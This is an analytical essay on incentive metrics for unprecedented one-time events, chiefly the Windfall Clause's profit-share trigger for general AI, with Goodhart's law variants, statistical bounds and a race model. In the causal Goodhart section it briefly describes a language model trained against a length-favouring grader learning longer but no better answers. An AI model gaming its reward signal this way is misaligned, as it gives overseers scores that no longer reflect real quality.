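# Incentive metrics for one-time events that cannot be tested in advance

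## What validation does for a metric, and what is lost without it

An incentive metric is a defined measurement on which a reward, a payment or a duty depends. Examples include sales figures that determine commissions, exam scores that decide university places and pollution readings that bring fines. Most such metrics concern recurring events, so the people who run them can check whether the numbers track what matters and change the metrics if they do not. This is harder when the measurement must be fixed in advance for a kind of event that has never happened before and whose first occurrence is the one that counts. The British Parliament had this problem in 1714, when it promised a reward for a way of finding longitude at sea. The World Bank had a version of it in 2017, when it sold bonds that were to release money for poor countries in a pandemic. AI companies have it now, because contracts,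 proposed pledges and safety policies attach consequences to general AI (AI able to do most intellectual work about as well as people) or to steps towards it.

In such cases, the designers lack validation, which means checking against observed outcomes that a metric tracks what it should. A case where validation works makes the loss easier to see.

### An ordinary metric

The obvious way for highway engineers to identify dangerous stretches of road is to count the crashes in police records, but crashes are rare, and a local road can take years to accumulate enough for a reliable judgement. *From Lagging to Leading* (Li, Shahane and colleagues, 2026) tested hard braking as a substitute, which a computer can detect from the wheel speeds that connected cars record. The team, most of them at Google, found hard braking on 18 times as many road segments as had reported crashes.

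Hard braking here is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what one cares about, the risk of a crash. It is also a leading measure because it changes before the harm occurs, while crash counts are a lagging measure because they change only afterwards. The American research institute RAND drew the same distinction between leading and lagging measures for self-driving cars in *Measuring Automated Vehicle Safety* (2018). It also separated a measure, which is a concept such as crashes with severe injury, from a metric, which is a definition exact enough to compute, such as crashes with injuries of grade 3 or higher on a standard scale per 100,000 vehicle miles.

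Suppose a road authority promises to rebuild any junction where drivers brake hard more than a fixed number of times per million miles. That number is the trigger. A miss occurs when the event happens but the trigger does not fire, as when people crash at a junction whose braking rate stays below the number. A false trigger occurs when the trigger fires without the event, as when a badly timed light makes everyone brake hard but nobody is hurt. Raising the number reduces false triggers but increases misses. With crash records, the authority can count both errors at every possible setting and choose the balance it prefers.

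### The usual course of validation

Validating a metric begins with comparing it against outcomes. Li and colleagues compared hard-braking rates on road segments in California and Virginia with ten years of police-reported crashes from each state, allowing for road type, ramps and the number of lanes. In both states, the segments with more hard braking had more crashes. At one notorious spot in California, where traffic from two busy freeways has to cross within about 100 metres, drivers braked hard at over 70 times the average rate for the state's freeways, and police recorded more than 80 crashes in ten years.

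The same study also shows that a relation validated in one place can be much weaker in another. The coefficient linking braking to crashes was 0.23 in Virginia and 0.02 in California, even though the two states were compared within the same decade and had much the same cars. An engineer who had calibrated a trigger on Virginia's roads and then used it in California would have overestimated the strength of the relation by a factor of about ten.

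After the comparison, designers adopt the metric, watch what people do, and revise it. Manheim (2023), in *Building less-flawed metrics*, notes that even good metrics tend to go awry as systems and behaviour change. He suggests that designers set a date for routine review and name in advance the conditions that would call for an extra one. A sales bonus, for example, may encourage pushy selling, which then shows up as fewer repeat customers. He also describes Britain's Year 1 phonics check, a reading test developed and validated to find children at risk of falling behind. Officials soon turned it into a way of grading teachers and schools, though the original validation gave no evidence that it was suited to that use.

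Most of this validation is impossible for a one-time event. There are no past cases, so nobody can compare the metric's readings with outcomes or count its misses at different thresholds. The trigger's first firing also releases the payment, so the designer gets no feedback before then. If the designer then learns that the threshold was wrong, there is no second event to apply the correction to.

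A less obvious loss is baseline data from people with no stake in the metric. Google aggregated and anonymised its braking records, so no driver stood to gain by braking more gently. If an insurer later gave discounts for smooth driving, a departure from the old pattern could expose gaming, which means changing the value of a metric without serving its purpose. A driver might, for example, learn to run yellow lights to avoid braking hard. When the only event comes after the contract, every reading that matters comes from people who already know what it will earn or cost them, and there is no earlier data free of that incentive to compare it with.

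Designers can look for substitutes for validation, but work on self-driving cars shows their limits. RAND considered using traffic infractions as a leading measure because human drivers with more infractions have more crashes later. It cautioned that this relation might not hold for automated vehicles, although people in the field assumed it would. Simulation tests a vehicle only against situations that somebody has thought of, and an event that occurs once in 10 million miles will probably never turn up during development. With cars, this gap narrows as fleets drive more miles on public roads, but a one-time event offers no comparable way to accumulate experience.

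### Manheim's requirements and the causal link

Manheim also defines seven properties that a designer should want in a metric, although his running text numbers only six and treats immediacy together with availability. He calls these properties desiderata, but they are called requirements here.

Cost is what people must spend to collect the data and compute the metric. Availability is whether the data already exist and how long they take to arrive. Immediacy is whether feedback reaches participants soon enough to guide what they do. Manheim's example is the end-of-year bonus, which may motivate less than a prompt reward. Simplicity means that participants understand the metric and what it implies for their behaviour, though he notes that people who understand a metric well enough to respond to it may also understand it well enough to manipulate it. Under fairness, he asks whether the metric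 is commensurate with the actual goal, whether it benefits some groups disproportionately, and whether the behaviour it encourages causes harm elsewhere. Trust depends on whether participants and administrators each believe that the other is not manipulating the data, and whether each could detect it if the other did. Non-corruptibility depends on who can alter the data and whether participants or administrators would gain by cheating.

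Hard braking does well on the early items of this list, since the sensors are already in the cars and the data arrive within weeks. It does less well on the later ones. A quiet road with few connected cars yields no braking events however dangerous it is, so its residents could wait a long time for a new junction. The counts belong to one company, and the road authority would have to trust that company's figures. Improving a metric on some items can also make it worse on others. Manheim expects closer monitoring of behaviour, for instance, to help fairness and non-corruptibility but worsen cost, availability and immediacy.

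RAND puts validity first among the properties of a good safety measure, ahead of feasibility, reliability and resistance to manipulation. Manheim treats it as a precondition and defines it strictly. A measure is valid only if it is causally related to the goal in the domain where people will use it. Correlation is not enough, because an incentive can destroy it. Manheim imagines a teacher who notices that students who ask questions learn more, and so gives marks for the number of questions. Questions had been a sign of curiosity, which marks do not produce. Students ask more questions, many of them pointless, and the class learns less than before.

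Manheim himself observes that this demand is awkward for leading measures, which typically have no clear causal relationship to the goal. Lagging measures are more exact and more closely connected to the goal, but they may come too late. He faults RAND for insisting that measures of vehicle safety rest on physics and then dropping that condition for leading measures.

The demand needs some restating for a trigger, because Manheim mostly has in mind metrics that reward effort, where doing well on the metric ought to bring about the goal. A trigger has to detect an event, such as the arrival of general AI, so the event must cause the metric to move. Without past cases, nobody can observe that causal link, but a designer can offer an argument about the mechanism. *Building Less Flawed Metrics* (Manheim, 2020), an earlier draft of the paper, similarly asks for metrics that draw on a model of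 how the measured quantity relates to the goal. Such an argument is weaker than a comparison with outcomes, but other people can inspect and challenge it before any money moves.

Manheim addresses the one-time case in a single sentence about the Windfall Clause, a proposal by O'Keefe and colleagues that AI companies commit in advance to share extraordinary profits. The proposal lists requirements for the trigger. Manheim considers some of these less generally applicable, and finds them interesting because the metrics are speculative and nobody can validate them before the one-time event they are meant to influence. He does not say which of his own remedies, such as secrecy or post hoc specification (choosing all or part of the metric after the event), would still work in such a case.

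### Goodhart's law in four variants

Goodhart's law is the best-known explanation for why a sound metric goes bad. In the early 1970s, central banks began targeting monetary quantities that had kept a stable relation to inflation. In most countries the relation then broke down, as Thomas and Uminsky (2020) recount in *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI*. The economist Charles Goodhart concluded in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to break down once policymakers try to use it for control. The central banks had validated their metrics against years of outcomes, and the metrics failed because they were adopted as targets.

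*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) splits the law into four mechanisms. A designer who cannot validate a metric can guard against some of them better than others.

Regressional Goodhart comes from noise. If the metric M is the goal G plus a random error, picking the cases with the highest M selects partly for high G and partly for lucky errors. A coach who recruits by height alone gets tall players, but the best few players among very tall people are unlikely to be the tallest. If G and the error are independent and normally distributed, with mean zero and the same spread, a reading of 4 implies an expected true value of only 2. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an essay on the theory of agents that are part of the world they act in, treats this as the easiest variant to beat, because the user can work out from Bayes' rule how far to discount a high reading.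 This requires an estimate of the size of the error, which people normally get from past pairs of readings and outcomes.

Causal Goodhart occurs when acting on the metric changes the relation between metric and goal. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a planner who uses a model of wind speeds to decide where to build windmills. The model is correct when the planner consults it, but windmills slow the wind, and enough of them in one area make the model wrong. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives an example from language model training. Informative answers tend to be long, so an automatic grader may learn to give long answers higher marks. Training a model to score well with that grader then produces longer answers that are no better.

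In adversarial Goodhart, other people exploit the metric for their own aims. The standard illustration is a story, which Manheim and Garrabrant call supposed, that British officials in India paid for dead cobras and so led people to breed them. In a documented case, Thomas and Uminsky report that some English hospitals responded to a target for emergency department waiting times by cancelling operations to free staff and keeping patients queuing in ambulances. According to official figures, 90% of patients were seen within four hours, but only 69% of patients surveyed said they were. The discrepancy came to light because the target applied to a steady stream of people who could describe their own wait, a check that a single event seldom allows.

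Extremal Goodhart concerns readings outside the range in which anyone has seen metric and goal together. Sometimes the cause is a simplified model: a straight line fits the ordinary cases well enough, and the curve that it ignores matters only further out. In other cases the world itself behaves differently beyond some point. A wind gauge may read too low once the wind exceeds what its makers designed it for, so that a severe storm does far more damage than the reading suggests, although everyone who checked the gauge on normal days found it accurate. Manheim and Garrabrant put the change of regime into a small model:

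G = M + x when M ≤ a, and G = M + y when M > a.

Readings below a, however many there are, fix x exactly and carry no information about y.

Extremal Goodhart does the most harm when the event lies outside all experience. A designer can at least leave a margin for noise, and can prepare for adversaries by pre-gaming, which means imagining before adoption how people will game the metric. Pre-gaming requires only a knowledge of what people want. A designer can also address the causal variant by thinking through what the contract itself will change. In the extremal variant, the missing quantity is y, a fact about conditions nobody has observed. *Embedded Agency* compares the step from regressional to extremal Goodhart to the step from interpolation to extrapolation, and adds that the sudden change of behaviour makes extremal Goodhart harder to anticipate.

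In Manheim and Garrabrant's account, selection pressure moves the system into unfamiliar conditions. A one-time event creates such conditions itself, even without selection pressure. For example, a threshold on company profits is based on how profits have behaved in an economy without general AI, but it would have to work in an economy with general AI. This problem would remain even if every company were honest.

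In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguish a weak form of the law, in which pushing the metric too far is useless for the goal, from a strong form, in which it harms the goal. They prove that which form holds depends on the tail of the distribution of the gap between metric and goal, and that a long tail favours the strong form. The tail consists of rare, large errors, and a short record usually contains none.

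The one way to avoid this problem is to meet the causal demand. If the link between event and metric rests on physics, arithmetic or the terms of a contract, rather than on a past correlation, there may be no particular reason to expect it to break at *a*. How many proposed triggers have such a link is a separate question.

### How little one success proves

Suppose the event comes and the trigger fires as it should. Anyone who wants to copy the design for another unprecedented event will ask how much this success proves, and statisticians have an exact answer from medicine, where small trials often end without a single case of the side effect that the doctors feared. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, derive it in two lines. If the true failure rate is π and the trials are independent, the chance of n successes and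 no failures is (1 − π)^n. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which this chance has fallen to 5%. Solving (1 − π)^n = 0.05 gives

π = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

| Successes without a failure (n) | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |

A design that fails almost one time in ten is still compatible with a record of thirty correct firings in a row, and one that fails nineteen times in twenty is compatible with a single correct firing. For larger samples, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* gives a shortcut, the rule of three, which puts the upper bound on the failure rate at roughly 3/n and agrees with the table at n = 30 and beyond. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) cites a 1983 discussion by Hanley and Lippman-Hand for the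 general warning that the absence of observed events does not justify concluding that the risk is zero.

Nobody starts from complete ignorance, as a Bayesian may point out, but a modest prior changes little. Someone who at first considered every failure rate equally likely would, after one success, put the 95% limit at about 78%. A much lower figure has to come from prior reasons to trust the mechanism rather than from the observation. The formula also assumes that the trials resemble one another, so thirty triggers in thirty unrelated contracts would hardly count as thirty trials of one design.

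Before a one-time event, any miss rate from 0 to 100% fits the record, because a trigger can only miss the event if the event happens. A designer can still test for false triggers, though imperfectly, by checking whether the trigger would have fired in past years. If it would not have fired in any of the past thirty, the 95% upper confidence bound on its false trigger rate is about 9.5% a year, provided that the coming years are like the past ones. The years just before general AI may be the least like the past, and false triggers seem most likely then because of heavy spending and bold claims. A trigger can also pass this test just because its threshold is very high, in which case it may also fail to fire during the event.

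## The Windfall Clause: a profit threshold for general AI

The Windfall Clause is a proposed contract in which an AI company promises, before it has a serious prospect of earning extraordinary profits, to give away part of any it earns. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020), a report for Oxford's Centre for the Governance of AI, develops the idea. Companies would sign voluntarily, but the promise would be legally binding. A separate body, the distributor, would receive the money and spend it to benefit people everywhere, including workers whom AI had made unemployable.

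The trigger compares a company's annual profits before income tax with gross world product (GWP), the value of everything the world economy produces in a year. The report counts profits of roughly 1% of GWP as a windfall. GWP in 2025 was $118.35 trillion, according to *Gross Domestic Product for World (NYGDPMKTPCDWLD)*, a World Bank series on FRED, the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis's data website. A windfall that year would have meant profits of about $1.18 trillion. O'Keefe and colleagues found no company in history that had reached 1%.

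They do describe one company that tried to share an unexpected windfall. Union Minière du Haut-Katanga, a mining company in the Belgian Congo, made huge profits from uranium during the development of the atomic bomb. Worried about criticism and nationalisation, it offered the colonial government a cheque for social welfare in 1946, worth between $22 million and $109 million in 2015 dollars. The governor declined because he did not want to draw attention to the size of the profits. Nobody had agreed on an amount or a recipient beforehand, whereas signatories to a windfall clause would agree on both before there was any windfall to share.

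### Which event the threshold detects

A shorter conference paper, also titled *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019), defines extremely large profits as profits a company could not earn without making economically transformative advances in AI. If a threshold really is that high, no oil company or phone maker could reach it without such advances, so it cannot be triggered falsely. But general AI could arrive and leave every company below the threshold. O'Keefe and colleagues accept this. They answer the objection that the clause will never come into play by saying that it is meant for scenarios with a windfall and that other policies should deal with the rest.

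How well the profit threshold works therefore depends on which event the clause is supposed to detect. If the event is the concentration of AI's gains in one company, profits as a share of GWP come close to measuring it directly, so the designer hardly needs a track record for the metric. If the event is the arrival of general AI, profits are a lagging proxy, since a company has to build the system, sell its services and close its books before its reported profits rise. Most of the proposal's aims, such as limiting inequality and the political power of a few shareholders, concern concentration. Unemployment is the exception, because people can lose their jobs to general AI whether one company profits from it or fifty do.

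### The six requirements

O'Keefe and colleagues call the rule that turns profits into payments the windfall function, and they list six properties that it should have.

*Transparency* means that outsiders can easily tell whether a signatory has paid what it owes. This avoids costly disputes and earns the signatory more public credit. Courts are also more likely to enforce unambiguous terms.

*Scale-sensitivity* means that the amount owed depends on the size of the world economy at the time. A profit that would look like a windfall today might be unremarkable in a much larger economy, and AI could make the economy grow unusually fast. Manheim calls this "elasticity", the term used in the conference paper's table. The later name, scale-sensitivity, is clearer because economists already use "elasticity" for the percentage by which one quantity responds to another.

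*Adequacy* means the payments are large enough to make a real difference to the problems the proposal is meant to address, although O'Keefe and colleagues expect others will have to contribute too.

Under *pre-windfall commitment*, signatories owe small amounts as they approach the windfall level. These payments would show that signatories intend to keep their promise, and would test the arrangements.

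*Incentive alignment* means that a signatory is always better off earning more. If the total owed jumped at some profit level, a company near that level would have a reason to hold its profits down, for instance through unnecessary capital spending.

*Competitiveness* means that signing does not put a company at a serious disadvantage. Otherwise, companies that had not signed would be more likely to earn the windfall.

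None of the six covers whether the metric responds to general AI. Manheim calls this validity and treats it as a precondition. The proposal relies on the height of its profit threshold for validity.

### The illustrative function

O'Keefe and colleagues sketch a schedule, structured like income tax, to show that one function can roughly satisfy all six requirements. They stress that it is an illustration and probably not the best choice. The last column below follows from their rates.

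| Profits as a share of GWP | Rate on profits within the bracket | Total owed at the top of the bracket |
|---|---|---|
| 0% to 0.1% | 0% | nothing |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% | 0.009% of GWP |
| 1% to 10% | 20% | 1.809% of GWP |
| 10% to 100% | 50% | 46.809% of GWP |

A company with profits of 2% of GWP would pay nothing on the first 0.1%, 1% on the next 0.9% and 20% on the remaining 1%:

(0 × 0.1) + (0.01 × 0.9) + (0.2 × 1) = 0.209% of GWP.

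That is a little over a tenth of its profits. In the report's other example, a company earns $5 trillion from AI in 2060, in 2010 dollars, and GWP is $268 trillion, as the OECD forecasts. The company owes nothing on its first $268 billion. It owes 1% of the next $2.412 trillion, which is $24.12 billion, and 20% of the last $2.32 trillion, which is $464 billion. The total is $488.12 billion.

Because each rate applies only within its bracket, the total owed rises without a jump. A cruder clause might require 10% of all profits from any company that reached 1% of GWP. In 2025, the dollar of profit that took a company to that threshold would have cost it $118 billion under the cruder clause, compared with 20 cents under the illustrative function. A smooth schedule also limits the damage from a badly placed threshold, since a company slightly on the wrong side of it pays only slightly too much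 or too little.

### Why a company might sign early

O'Keefe and colleagues use the 2060 example to estimate what signing would cost. They suppose that a company in 2019 had a 1% chance of reaching those profits and would then owe $488.12 billion every year forever. Discounted at 10% a year, the payments are worth $64.9 billion in 2019, so a 1% chance of owing them has an expected cost of $649 million. For comparison, Gilead Sciences, the largest corporate cash donor of 2015, gave $414 million that year in the same 2010 dollars. This comparison makes the clause look more expensive than it is, because Gilead's figure covers a single year and the $649 million covers all future years.

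In return, a signatory might gain goodwill, find it easier to recruit researchers, and face less risk of punitive taxation or expropriation. These benefits would begin on signing, even though the signatory might never have to pay.

The low expected cost also matters legally. American directors must act in the company's interest. Courts in Delaware, where many large companies are incorporated, ask whether a corporate gift is reasonable, guided by the tax rule that lets a company deduct gifts of up to 10% of its taxable income. A payment on profits of 2% of GWP would already exceed that share. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that a court should judge the promise by its expected cost on the day of signing, as it would with stock options. Facebook gave Mark Zuckerberg options in 2005, when investors valued the company at $100 million, and the options eventually brought him over $5.3 billion before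 tax.

The commercial and legal arguments both depend on the windfall seeming improbable. O'Keefe and colleagues expect that a company with a clear prospect of a windfall would be less willing to sign, so they call the project time-sensitive. This is a problem for anyone who wants to improve the metric first, because designers will know most about how general AI earns money when the likely winner has the least reason to accept their terms.

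### What the small payments can test

With GWP at its 2025 level, a company would owe about $1.2 billion if its profits were 0.2% of GWP and $247 billion if they were 2%. The smaller payment would still test much of the process. The signatory would have to consolidate its accounts, both sides would have to accept a figure for GWP, and the distributor would have to exist and know what to do with the money. O'Keefe and colleagues add that people are more likely to negotiate the distributor's procedures on their merits when little is at stake. Years of early payments would also make it hard for a company to claim in court that it never meant the clause to be binding.

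The danger is extremal Goodhart, since a company that reliably pays small sums may not pay very large ones. A profitable company may pay $1.2 billion to avoid the bad publicity of refusing, but that motive may not be enough at 200 times the sum, when the company would also have more power to resist. O'Keefe and colleagues concede that a company with a windfall would be one of the most powerful organisations in the world and might bribe or threaten judges and lawmakers. They suggest choosing jurisdictions with strong courts, giving the distributor a stake in the company, making the signatory pay the distributor's lawyers, and giving the distributor access to any AI that would help the signatory in litigation. Most of these protections would remain untested during a period of small payments without disputes.

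The small payments cannot show that 1% of GWP is the right threshold for general AI either, and they may come from companies other than the one that develops it. O'Keefe and colleagues think profits are unlikely to jump quickly from the first bracket to the third, so they expect a signatory to have plenty of practice before its obligations grow. That is plausible for a company that is already very profitable. But a developer that reached general AI after years of losses could pass through the range of small payments in a year or two if its income grew fast enough.

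### Companies already past the first line

O'Keefe and colleagues checked their brackets against 2018 profits. Saudi Aramco, the state oil company, earned about $111 billion, or 0.129% of GWP. Apple came second with $59.5 billion, or 0.07%. They later write that no company is yet profitable enough to owe anything, but by their own figures Aramco was $25 billion over the 0.1% line and would have owed about $250 million. They also used Apple's profit after tax, although they define profits as income before tax. Apple's 2018 annual report lists $72.9 billion before tax, or 0.085% of GWP, which is still below the line.

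Other companies have since crossed it. The table compares pre-tax profits from annual reports with the World Bank's GWP for the same year. Apple's financial year ends in September and Microsoft's in June, so the periods do not match exactly.

| Company and financial year | Profit before tax | GWP | Share of GWP | Owed under the function |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple, 2021 | $109.2 billion | $98.78 trillion | 0.111% | $104 million |
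| Apple, 2024 | $123.5 billion | $111.67 trillion | 0.111% | $118 million |
| Alphabet, 2024 | $119.8 billion | $111.67 trillion | 0.107% | $81 million |
| Microsoft, 2025 | $123.6 billion | $118.35 trillion | 0.104% | $53 million |

The 0.1% line can give false positives as a test for general AI, because a company can cross it without having built one. Apple crossed it in 2021, more than a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and made its money mainly from phones and the services that run on them. AI contributed to some of the later profits, for instance through cloud computing, but Alphabet still made most of its money from advertising, and Microsoft from business software and cloud services.

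These false triggers would cost companies little, though, because the 1% rate is close to the share of pre-tax profits that a typical company in the Fortune 500, a list of the largest American companies by revenue, already gives to charity. The serious obligations start at 1% of GWP, nearly eight times the share that the report gives for Aramco in 2018. A merger of the world's most profitable companies might reach that level without AI, but ordinary growth in phones or oil would not. False triggers at that level are therefore a minor worry, much smaller than the risk of misses.

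### How general AI could arrive without a windfall

CNBC reported in September 2024 that OpenAI expected to lose about $5 billion that year on revenue of $3.7 billion. A developer that is losing money owes nothing under the function, however close its systems are to general AI. For its profits to reach 1% of GWP in 2025, a company with a pre-tax margin of 30% would have needed revenue of $3.9 trillion.

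Heavy reinvestment could keep profits low even after the event. Companies generally deduct research spending, including the cost of training models, from profits in the year they incur it, and deduct the cost of data centres over several years as depreciation. A developer with revenue of $1.5 trillion could spend nearly all of it on its next system and report almost no profit. The illustrative function discourages deliberate waste, because the company always keeps at least half of an extra dollar, but it doesn't affect investment that the company wants to make anyway. In a race to build better systems, a company could spend this way without trying to game the clause, and the distributor would still receive nothing. The requirement of competitiveness even supports this result, since it means the clause should not force signatories to cut investment too far.

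The gains could also go to customers. If several companies offered general AI of similar quality, competition would push its price towards the cost of running it and keep the sellers' profits modest. O'Keefe and colleagues give three reasons to expect a more concentrated market: serving one more customer costs little, large companies hold more data, and a system that applies what it learns in one field to another favours companies active in many fields. They also consider the case in which skills transfer badly and AI produces a separate monopoly in each industry.

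That second case shows a weakness in any threshold that applies company by company. Suppose thirty monopolies each earned 0.9% of GWP. Together they would take 27% of world output as profit, yet each would owe only 0.008% of GWP, for a total of 0.24%. A single company with the same 27% would owe 10.3%, because its profits would exceed the 1% line that none of the thirty had crossed. A designer could fix this by adding up the profits of all signatories, but each company's bill would then depend on its rivals' results.

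### Evading the clause

A signatory might try to avoid the clause by booking its profits in a subsidiary, or in a parent company that had never signed. O'Keefe and colleagues would bind the parent and count the whole group's profits, wherever it earned them. Accounting rules already require a parent company to include its majority-owned subsidiaries in its statements. Multinationals often avoid tax by keeping profits in low-tax countries, but the clause would still count those profits. A company also could not pay out the money as dividends first, because the law allows dividends only from what remains after liabilities, and a binding clause creates a liability.

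A company might instead sell its AI to a buyer outside the clause. O'Keefe and colleagues respond with the example of assets worth $X trillion, of which the clause would take two thirds. The clause would also take its share of the sale price, which counts as profit, so shareholders would lose money at any price below $X trillion. According to the report, directors who accepted less would be failing in their duty.

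The argument depends on the clause taking the same share of the sale price as of the later profits. Under a progressive function these shares can differ, especially if the sale comes early. For example, a developer with no other profits might have a project with a 1% chance of earning $5 trillion in a single year, with GWP at its 2025 level. Ignoring discounting, the project is worth $50 billion before any payment under the clause. If the developer keeps it and succeeds, it owes about $774 billion, so the clause has an expected cost of $7.7 billion. If it sells the project for $50 billion, its profits stay below 0.1% of GWP and it owes nothing. The seller and a buyer not bound by the clause can share the $7.7 billion without breaching any duty to shareholders. A clause could close this gap by requiring any buyer of the technology to sign as well.

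Investors may also prefer companies that have made no such promise. To address this, the report suggests that signatories could make their donations in shares and issue new shares with a prior claim on windfall profits. Under *FHI Report*, a forum post announcing the proposal, a commenter with five years' experience as an equity analyst called this either ineffective or too easy to exploit. If the clause covers only the shares that exist at signing, a company with 80 shares can cut the top rate from 50% to 44.4% by issuing 10 more. A start-up could keep issuing shares to investors and staff until the covered part had shrunk to about 1%, then buy back the rest. The reply mentioned later advice to create a special class of shares at signing, with almost no initial value and the lowest claim on the company, and to hold them in trust.

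The same discussion includes the objection that the clause would discourage investment. An investment that returns 20% before tax would return only 5% after corporate tax of 25% and a clause payment of 50%. The 50% rate is the highest and applies only to profits above 10% of GWP. At the clause's 20% rate, the same investment would return 11%. The reply was that the clause would discourage innovation to some extent, but that its benefits probably outweigh this effect.

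### An uncertain denominator

The other half of the metric, GWP, is published late and then revised. In December 2025, FRED showed the World Bank's estimate for 2024 as $110.98 trillion, and by the end of June 2026 the estimate had risen to $111.67 trillion. Revisions continue for years. DBnomics' *World*, a copy of the International Monetary Fund's (IMF's) figures from 2020, lists $85.69 trillion for 2018, while the IMF's *World Economic Outlook* of April 2026 lists $87.17 trillion for the same year.

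Forecasts for the current year change more. The IMF's *Statistical Appendix* (2025), published in October, put GWP for 2026 at $123.59 trillion, and six months later the forecast was $126.30 trillion. A company with profits of $1.5 trillion would owe $64.0 billion on the first figure and $58.8 billion on the second. A 2% revision changes the bill by 8% because, near the threshold, most of the payment depends on the small amount by which profits exceed 1% of GWP. The parties could use a provisional payment and correct it once better figures appeared.

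They would also have to say which GWP they mean. The IMF puts world output for 2025 at $118.2 trillion at market exchange rates and $210.3 trillion at purchasing power parity, which adjusts for differences in price levels between countries. At purchasing power parity, none of the profits in the table above would have reached 0.1% of GWP. O'Keefe and colleagues propose naming a body such as the World Bank in the contract, but this determines which figure to use only if the contract also names the series and the date of the estimate.

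General AI itself would change the denominator far more than statistical revisions do. In the 2060 example, the report assumes that the OECD's GWP forecast of $268 trillion holds even if advanced AI has arrived, though it notes in a footnote that GWP could be higher. If AI had doubled GWP to $536 trillion, a profit of $5 trillion would fall below 1% of it, and the payment would drop from $488 billion to about $45 billion. Scale-sensitivity requires some reduction, since the same profit would be a smaller part of the economy. But the payment would fall more than tenfold even though AI had transformed the economy more thoroughly than in the original example.

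### Other triggers

O'Keefe and colleagues sketch several variations. A threshold based on absolute profits would be simpler than one based on a share of GWP, but it would ignore economic growth. A continuously rising rate would eliminate brackets but be harder to understand. The terms could also depend on a company's prospects when it signs, so that a company more likely to succeed would promise a smaller share because it is more likely to have to pay. Another option is to cap investors' returns, as OpenAI did in 2019.

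The report calls market capitalisation, the total value of a company's shares, an especially promising variation. A company can hold down its reported profits fairly easily, but it cannot push down its share price without upsetting its shareholders. Market value also responds earlier because investors pay for profits they expect, so a loss-making developer could set off the trigger well before it earned anything. The drawback, which the report acknowledges, is that a company might have to pay in a year without profits.

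Investors can also be wrong, and a trigger based on market value would fire on a boom in expectations whether or not general AI followed. In October 2026, the IMF's chief economist, Silvana Tenreyro, said one of the main risks to the world economy was a reassessment of AI's profitability that would hit investment and asset prices (Khaleej Times, *AI investment props up global growth, but war and debt threaten outlook*, 2026). Payment in shares would suit such a trigger better than cash. The report describes bonds that the distributor could convert into shares once the company passed a set level. If the boom then collapsed, the distributor's shares would lose value along with everyone else's, and the company would not have spent cash it needed.

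One part of the proposal postpones a decision until after the event. O'Keefe and colleagues think a well-designed global tax should replace the clause, but a poorly designed national tax should not. They doubt that anyone could write this distinction into a contract in advance, so they suggest that a signatory could petition an independent international body to decide whether a given tax should replace some or all of its payments. This is a limited form of post hoc specification, since the profit threshold stays fixed while a later judgement can change the amount owed.

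### A model of the decision to sign

Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, asked whether companies would want to join such a clause, and whether joining would make them more careful. They added the clause to a 2016 model of an AI race. Each company has a capability *c*, drawn at random between zero and some maximum, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. Safety slows a company down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the highest score wins. The winner's *s* is both the probability of avoiding disaster and the winner's payoff. Each loser receives (1 − *e*)*s*, where *e*, called enmity, is how bad it is to see a rival win, on a scale where 1 is as bad as a disaster.

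Suppose everyone knows everyone's capability and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader's safety level is *s*, the runner-up could overtake by setting its safety just below *s* − Δ. It would then receive about *s* − Δ instead of the (1 − *e*)*s* it would get by losing, so it gains by overtaking whenever *s* is greater than Δ/*e*. The leader's safety level can therefore be at most Δ/*e*. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the winner's safety is 0.4, and disaster follows 60% of the time.

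Under the clause, the winner gives away a share τ of the prize. Companies may value the donated money less than money they keep, and a second number, donation enmity or *d*, measures this from 0 (just as good) to 1 (as bad as a disaster). The clause has two effects. It multiplies every payoff by 1 − τ*d*, and it reduces enmity from *e* to

*e*(1 − τ) / (1 − τ*d*).

When the winner has to share, losing is less bad, so the runner-up has less reason to neglect safety and the leader can take more precautions. For the same race with *d* = 0.4, the formulas give the following results.

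| Share pledged (τ) | Winner's safety | Winner's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 10% | 0.43 | 0.41 |
| 50% | 0.64 | 0.51 |
| 71% | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| 100% | 1.00 | 0.60 |

The winner does best with the smallest pledge that makes its victory completely safe. Although it gives away most of the prize, it is still better off, because without the clause there would probably have been no prize.

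Bova and colleagues distinguish early clauses, which companies accept before they know their capabilities, from late ones, which they accept when all capabilities are public. In a moderately dangerous race between two companies, both would join an early clause that gave away the whole prize if donation enmity was no more than about 0.4. They would tolerate more enmity in a more dangerous race, such as one with more competitors. For a late clause, some acceptable pledge exists whenever *d* is at most 1/(1 + *s*), where *s* is the winner's safety without the clause. Companies are often more willing to join late than early, but in very hostile races the early clause can be easier to agree on.

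This seems to contradict the warning from O'Keefe and colleagues that time is running out, but the two groups count different benefits. O'Keefe and colleagues weigh the cost of the payments against benefits such as goodwill. Bova and colleagues add a safer race, which matters more as the danger becomes visible. Both approaches give the same answer for a company with a commanding lead. In the model, a leader ahead by at least *e* is already perfectly safe, so a clause can only cost it money. It would also be the company most likely to earn the windfall.

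The model assumes away nearly everything that makes the trigger difficult. In it, there is only one winner, who always triggers the clause, and no company can earn a windfall without risking disaster. It has no accounts, GWP or threshold. Bova and colleagues also make the clause conditional on every competitor having signed. This gives companies a reason to join, since nobody pays unless all have agreed, but one company outside the agreement could cancel everyone's obligation. The clause in the 2020 report would bind each signatory whether or not the others signed.

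If the trigger fails with probability *m*, regardless of who wins, a pledge of τ has the same effect as a pledge of (1 − *m*)τ that never fails. A pledge to give away everything, with a trigger that fails half the time, is therefore equivalent to the 50% row of the table, and safety falls from 1.00 to 0.64. This calculation is optimistic because it treats failures as random. A winner that can shift or hide its profits has some control over *m*, and rivals who expect it to do so will race as if there were no clause.

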